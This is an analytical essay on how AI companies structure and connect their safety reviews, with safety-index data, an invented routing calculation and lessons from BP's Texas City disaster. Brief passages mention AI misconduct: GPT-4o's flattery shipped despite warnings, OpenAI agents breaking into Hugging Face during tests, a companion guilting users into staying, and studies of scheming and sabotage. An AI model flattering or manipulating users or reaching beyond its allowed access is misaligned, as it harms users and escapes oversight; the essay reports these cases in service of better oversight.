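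The other indicators for present harms are four groups of standard safety tests, plus protection against harmful fine-tuning, labelling of AI-generated material, and user privacy. The institute acknowledges that these measures leave out much of the harm linked to chatbots, including psychosis and self-harm, and probably understate the problem. For example, OpenAI received a B for present harms in July 2025, the best grade in that edition, less than three months after it had withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o update.

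One reviewer raised a similar objection to the risk-assessment grades, arguing that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and that the focus is "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The objection is a fair caution for the public about interpreting such grades, because a company can test thoroughly for bioweapons and do well on risk assessment while its chatbot harms vulnerable people in ways those tests aren't designed to detect.

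### Measuring handovers

None of the index's 37 indicators measures whether trust and safety, responsible-AI review and frontier-risk review pass findings to each other. The risk governance indicator covers clear ownership and independent oversight, and others cover reporting incidents to governments and protecting whistleblowers. An employee might use a whistleblowing channel when a normal handover fails, but a good channel does not mean that normal handovers work.

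One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company has a central risk function that coordinates all its AI risk management. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored 0%. Microsoft's score is partly due to the method, which gave no credit for the company's Responsible AI Council and central risk catalogue because they lie outside its frontier framework. A company could also get full marks for a central function that handled only frontier risks.

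OpenAI and Anthropic each got 75%, another high score, for reporting risks to senior management and the board. These reports help a chief executive make decisions, but they may not reach a product reviewer who could use the same findings.

All twelve companies scored 10% or less on looking for kinds of risk that their frameworks do not already list. This rating is the most relevant to hazards nobody has been assigned to examine, but it would not have captured OpenAI's failure with GPT-4o very well, because sycophancy was already a known problem.

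A useful indicator would track what happens to actual findings. An assessor could take 100 significant findings from each process over a year and record whether each one reached someone with the power to act, how long that took, and whether anything changed. If 90 of the frontier team's findings reached such a person but only 40 of the trust-and-safety team's did, the company would know where to look for the problem, which it couldn't learn from an overall grade of C. Internal auditors could do this more easily than outsiders because most of the records are confidential.

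### How the studies compare with the incidents

The interviews make the failed warnings at Meta and X look less exceptional. Interviewees at many other companies described similar resistance to reviews that would delay or limit a product, though usually over less shocking matters.

The ratings and the incident reports agree most clearly about authority and internal use. The Future of Life Institute recommends ending OpenAI leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. OpenAI disclosed in its survey answers that outside safety testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute advised it to assess the risks of internal use before such use begins. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, more than a month before OpenAI's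 agents broke into Hugging Face, so its concern did not come from hindsight. Earlier outside testing might not have prevented the break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own tests, but the institute was right to worry about internal use.

These studies are much less useful for understanding Tumbler Ridge. The index can count a shooting as a major incident, but it has no indicator for when a company should tell the police about a dangerous user. The review of responsible-AI work does not address that decision either. Shulruff and Menking's interviews are more relevant, but they cannot show how OpenAI reached its decision.

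The largest omission is successful reviews. If a reviewer delayed a launch for two weeks to fix a memory feature, the delay would probably never lead to an incident report, and it would not improve the company's rating unless the company published it. Without a count of such cases, researchers cannot calculate how often warnings fail, or whether they fail more often when they have to pass between teams.

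## Arguments for joining the reviews and for keeping them apart

Because there is so little evidence on handovers, the choice between separate and joined reviews depends heavily on arguments about how organisations work. These arguments are easier to test on the two extremes, though most companies would probably choose something in between. A company could have three specialist teams, each with its own cases and decision-maker, or one merged team that handles everything from biological weapons to users' loneliness.

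### The case for separate teams

Very few people can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone grow a pathogen, and a separate frontier-risk review lets a company reserve their time for that work instead of having them review shopping assistants. Much of what they read is also dangerous. If testers get a model to write a working protocol for a weapon, as few people as possible should see it.

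The need for secrecy is only a limited reason to keep the reviews apart, because colleagues can usually act on a finding without the dangerous details. A product reviewer needs to know that a memory feature weakens the model's refusals, but she doesn't need the dangerous instructions the model produced. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes ways to give people different levels of access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, for example, it relied mainly on responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. A reviewer working this way has to trust the answers, but this should be less of a problem inside a company, where a colleague with full access can check them. Scarce expertise is therefore a good reason to have specialists do the assessments, but they can still share their conclusions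 with other reviewers.

In a merged team, routine reviews could also crowd out frontier-risk reviews. Ordinary product launches far outnumber new frontier models, and an upcoming launch will usually feel more urgent than a catastrophe that may never happen.

A manager can reduce this problem by reserving some staff for severe risks. Hospitals can admit patients with heart attacks and sprained ankles through the same door because a nurse can tell them apart, but a reviewer may not recognise a new AI hazard as severe until someone has studied it. The crowding could also go the other way, since a merged team led by people who worry mostly about bioweapons might neglect lonely users just as badly.

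The last argument for separation is that a distinct body would have more power to stop a release. With a short list of dangers and written conditions for halting, it can refuse a release without seeming to object to everything. If the same people also request changes to hundreds of products, executives may get used to bargaining with them and treat a refusal as negotiable. The oversight board that Stix and colleagues propose for internal use would have the advantage here because its job would be narrow.

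Being separate does not give a review body much power, though. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is separate and can only make recommendations. A refusal to approve a launch is more likely to stand if the reviewers have the formal right to refuse, can reach the board without going through the executives who want the launch, and don't depend on those executives for their careers. A company could give a merged team the same protections. Still, a narrow power is probably easier to defend than a broad one. Few executives would publicly oppose a rule against releasing a model that helps people build bioweapons. A general power to stop any product that might harm someone would affect almost every launch, and the company would soon be tempted to weaken it.

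### The case for one team

One argument for joining the reviews is that harm usually comes from a model, a product and its users together. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) notes that most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and responses, without the interface or its users, and that scores therefore often fail to predict how safe a product is in use. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, found that the main patterns of harm involved deployment, institutional practices, interaction design and misuse, not just the model. For example, companies often check a chatbot's replies one at a time, and every reply can pass even if the conversation makes a child emotionally dependent over several weeks.

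One team could examine the voice companion's model, memory and young users together. But a company can also do this without merging teams, as Microsoft did when its reviewers and red team examined Copilot Cowork as a complete product. Records of past incidents are also a poor guide to disasters that have not happened yet. In a biological attack, the model's knowledge would probably matter more than the app's design. There is therefore strong evidence for testing whole products, but weaker evidence for merging the teams that test them.

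Separate teams also have to sort hazards before they understand them. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same unsafe action can be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a catastrophe in another. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is less harmful in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that many supposed safety problems, including deception, have meaning only in a specific context.

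Suppose an AI companion tells a user that it will be heartbroken if he logs off. A product designer may have written the line to make the character more charming. A customer may have changed the companion's instructions to keep people talking. Or the model may have learned in training to keep users talking by making them feel guilty. A different team would handle the case under each explanation, and only an investigation can show which explanation is right.

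A merged team would still have to assign the case to someone, and that person would start with their own assumptions. But they could change their mind more easily, because they would only have to ask a colleague for help, whereas a reviewer in a separate team might have to persuade another department to open a case. Separate teams can get some of the same benefit if they treat the original label as provisional and let anyone challenge it.

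Separate reviews may also leave no one responsible for hazards on the boundary between them. Schuett (2023) observed in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible only for catastrophic risks, while Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council mostly upheld the company's AI principles. Neither company seemed to have a team that managed risk as a whole. Schuett relied on public information, and both companies have since changed their arrangements. However, neither has publicly named anyone who must act if a chatbot makes its users dependent on it.

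If one team handled all the reviews, nobody could dismiss a hazard such as loneliness as another department's job. That would be an improvement, but it would not give the team more time. A team with 50 hazards to examine and enough staff for 30 would still leave 20 unexamined, and outsiders would find this harder to notice because every hazard would officially have an owner.

### A calculation about routing

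An invented example makes the trade-off between specialist skill and sorting errors clearer. Suppose a company faces 100 hazards on the boundary between its reviews, such as the memory feature that weakens a model's refusals. Separate specialists catch one of these hazards only if it reaches the right team, with probability *r*, and that team then recognises it, with probability *s*. A merged team recognises it with probability *d*. Merging catches more of these hazards if:

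*d* > *r* × *s*

If *r* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.9, the right specialists receive 80 of the 100 hazards and recognise 72, so merging does better only if *d* exceeds 0.72. The table adds two ways to improve separate teams, again with invented numbers.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Boundary hazards caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 0.8 × 0.9 | 72 |
| A merged team with *d* = 0.75 | 0.75 | 75 |
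| Separate specialists who pass on half of the misrouted hazards | 0.72 + (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9) | 81 |
| Separate specialists with better routing (*r* = 0.95) | 0.95 × 0.9 | 85.5 |

A merged team that recognises 75% of the hazards it reviews can still catch more than specialist teams that recognise 90%, because some cases may go to the wrong specialists. Separate teams can catch more than the merged team if they sort cases better or correct their mistakes.

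Most hazards may fall clearly within one team's area rather than on the boundary between teams. If these clear-cut hazards always reach the right specialists, separate teams catch 90 out of every 100. A merged team that caught 75% of both kinds would catch 3 more boundary hazards per 100 but 15 fewer clear-cut ones per 100. It would catch more overall only if boundary hazards outnumbered clear-cut ones by more than five to one.

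A merged team could avoid that loss by keeping its biologists and giving them the biology cases. But someone on the team would then have to decide which cases were about biology, so the team would still have the routing problem on a smaller scale.

The formula treats every hazard as equally serious, though one missed weapons hazard could matter more than all the others together. It ignores false alarms, cost and delay. It assumes that routing and recognition are independent, but an unfamiliar hazard is probably hard both to route and to recognise. Perhaps most importantly, it counts a hazard as caught once someone recognises it, even if the company does not act on it. OpenAI launched the April 2025 version of GPT-4o even though its Model Behavior team had recognised that the model was too flattering.

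Nobody has published values of *r*, *s* or *d* for any AI company, so the calculation cannot settle the argument. But a company could estimate them by planting test cases in its own review system and tracking where they went.

### How good injury figures misled BP

Oil refineries also have two kinds of safety work. Personal safety prevents slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety prevents leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. BP's success at personal safety hid serious failures in its process safety.

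On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed and escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

According to the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), managers at the refinery told a visiting senior executive in July 2004 that the site had achieved its "best ever" injury rate. But the number of times hazardous material escaped from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The injury rate also excluded deaths, so it could be low even in a year when three workers died at the site.

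The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004. BP dropped a process-safety measure, the share of required actions that staff completed, from the scheme in 2003. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. Executives considered intervening at Texas City but held back because the injury rate had improved.

The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries and concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. It found several "weak process safety voices" scattered around the company and no senior leader for process safety in the refining business. According to the CSB, BP had broken up the central process-safety group it inherited from Amoco, the previous owner of the Texas City refinery. At that refinery, a process-safety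 manager and four coordinators worked inside the general health and safety department.

This is good evidence for giving severe risks their own measures and a senior advocate. An AI company that moved its frontier testers into a large product-review department could weaken them in the same way, especially if executives judged the department by one number, such as the percentage of harmless replies.

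But sorting incidents into categories also caused trouble at BP. The vent system involved in the explosion had been part of eight earlier incidents. BP recorded five as environmental releases, and three never entered any company database. It investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. Someone who had seen all eight together would have had a much better chance of recognising the danger.

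The Baker panel stressed that an effective system for personal safety does not ensure an effective one for process safety. Its recommendation of an "integrated and comprehensive process safety management system" meant joining up the parts of process safety, not merging process safety with personal safety. But the panel also believed that most accidents of both kinds stem from poor management systems. That is a reason to share incident reporting and audits even if specialists assess the hazards separately.

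Cost-cutting is a rival explanation for the disaster. The CSB blamed years of it, including targeted budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% for 2005, when much of the refinery was in disrepair. The Baker panel lacked enough information to determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld funding from safety projects to save money. BP had formed and funded the panel at the CSB's urging, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. Under its charter, the panel was not to assign blame.

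Managers also had direct warnings. Eight days before the explosion, a safety plan for the site warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Better figures would have made the danger harder to ignore but might not have persuaded executives to spend the money.

The CSB called on BP to appoint a director with process safety expertise, improve its incident reporting and use new safety indicators. By April 2025, the CSB had closed 25 of the 26 recommendations from its investigation, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). A closed recommendation suggests that someone responded to it, but doesn't prove that refineries became safer.

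### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

BP's official figures and bonuses covered the smaller harms, while AI companies' formal thresholds mostly cover catastrophic dangers. An AI company could therefore easily make the opposite mistake to BP's and treat good results on bioweapons tests as evidence that its chatbot is safe for ordinary users.

The two kinds of hazard are also more closely connected in AI than in process safety. A worker's slip on the stairs reveals almost nothing about the level of liquid in a tower, but a chatbot's everyday failures come from the same model that frontier testers examine. If long conversations weaken its refusals about self-harm, they may also weaken its refusals about weapons. Findings from ordinary products should therefore be more useful to frontier testers than injury rates were to process-safety engineers, so it is more important to pass them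 on.

Refinery engineers also knew that overfilling a tower was dangerous, and many of the failures at Texas City involved known precautions that BP had not taken. AI reviewers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. They also have less time to work this out. The vent system at Texas City dated from the 1950s, while *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* puts the interval between major frontier model releases at roughly 110 days. BP's history is therefore more useful for understanding how safety figures can mislead than for deciding how an AI company should arrange its teams.

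### Shared intake with specialist assessment

A company could keep its specialists but receive all hazard reports through one channel. A small group would read each report and send it to the right team, or to two teams if the case is doubtful. Microsoft's routing system already does part of this for planned products. Shared intake improves *r* without reducing *s*, so it does much better than a merged team in the invented example.

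The hard part of keeping a shared record is deciding what to put in it. BP had a computer system for reporting incidents and safety concerns, but the Baker panel found that some refineries entered only major incidents, others added near misses, and others recorded every kind of safety concern. Many employees found the result unwieldy and unhelpful. An AI company would need common rules on what to report, and people with enough time and knowledge to filter the reports. It would also have to keep dangerous details out of the shared record, perhaps by describing a weapons finding in one sentence and storing the evidence elsewhere.

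Shared intake does not help with a hazard that nobody reports, such as the slowly growing loneliness of the companion's users.

### One named owner for each hazard

Naming an owner for each hazard addresses that problem more directly. The person responsible for emotional dependence, for example, would have to arrange for someone to measure it, even if nobody had complained. Specialists could still do the work, but the owner would have to explain why if it wasn't done. The company would also need a default owner for hazards missing from its list, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for them.

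BP's experience suggests that naming one accountable person is not enough. The company already believed in a "single point of accountability", always a person and never a committee. It gave refinery managers broad freedom to run their plants and held them accountable for everything, including goals that conflicted. They were responsible for profits, but the Baker panel found that BP had not clearly defined what it expected of them on process safety.

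The person responsible for reducing users' emotional dependence should not also be responsible for increasing the number of daily users. She would need access to usage data, a budget for studies, and either the authority to require changes or quick access to someone with that authority, because otherwise she would mainly be someone to blame when problems arose.

### A duty to pass on findings

Requiring teams to pass on their findings takes less work than reorganising them. If frontier testers found that a model was unusually persuasive but below the threshold, they would have to tell the reviewers of any companion app built on it. In the invented example, passing on half of the misrouted hazards was enough for separate teams to do better than the merged team.

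That gain depends on people recognising when a finding matters to another team, which is hard if they know little about that team's work. If they pass on everything to be safe, the recipients will stop reading. A workable rule would list the kinds of finding that must go to another team, such as any product change that weakens refusals, and require the recipient to reply by a deadline with a decision and a reason.

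Recipients should also get the original finding, not only a summary. At BP, staff combined the figures from different refineries as reports moved up the company, until senior managers could no longer see how each one was doing. The CSB found that a 2004 report to BP's chief executive praised progress on safety without mentioning the three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City that year.

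People must also feel safe reporting concerns. BP had a confidential hotline, but its American refineries received only two process-safety concerns through it in 2005. Most of the hourly workers the panel interviewed had never heard of the hotline, and some of those who knew about it doubted it was anonymous. A written duty to report will achieve little at an AI company where employees expect to get into trouble for delaying a launch.

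### Internal audit across all the reviews

Internal auditors examine how well a company manages its risks, and they report to the board rather than to the executives whose work they check. Schuett explains their role through the Three Lines Model, which is especially popular in finance. In this model, the people who make products are responsible for managing the risks, other staff advise and challenge them, and auditors independently check the whole arrangement. At an AI company, auditors would be well placed to trace findings from one team to another.

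Schuett also recommends that everyone who checks a company use the same terms and risk categories, share information and combine their reports where appropriate. Otherwise a board can receive several separate reports and still miss a hazard that none of them covers. This would be a useful way to join the reviews, because directors could compare them while the teams stayed separate.

Audits can examine the model itself, the systems around it, such as monitoring and access controls, or how the company makes decisions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* finds that audits of decision-making are the cheapest and go out of date most slowly, but can lose touch with technical reality. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An AI company's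 auditors could similarly confirm that testers fill in a handover form every month without checking whether "nothing to report" is accurate. To check, they would need to compare some of the forms with the test results.

Auditing only the tests would also be inadequate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that product testing alone cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm. A good score doesn't show that the company will maintain its oversight or resist commercial pressure to weaken its safeguards. Other safety-critical industries require proof that people in safety roles are competent, but AI has no comparable system for the people who evaluate models.

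Audits also have serious limits. The Baker panel found that BP's audits concentrated on legal compliance and on whether the required systems existed, rather than on whether those systems worked. Some findings recurred, which suggested that nobody had fixed the underlying causes. Schuett warns that executives can find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. A permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs would ease the skills shortage and could limit how much secret material each specialist sees.

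The slow pace of audits is harder to fix. If a company releases a major model every 110 days, it will release about three between annual audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. Auditors are therefore more likely to find that handovers fail repeatedly than to catch a failure before a particular launch.

Auditors cannot stop a launch themselves. Their main advantage is that they can tell directors what executives have left out. By Hagey's account, Sam Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. An auditor who knew about it could have told them, but the directors would still have had to decide what to do.
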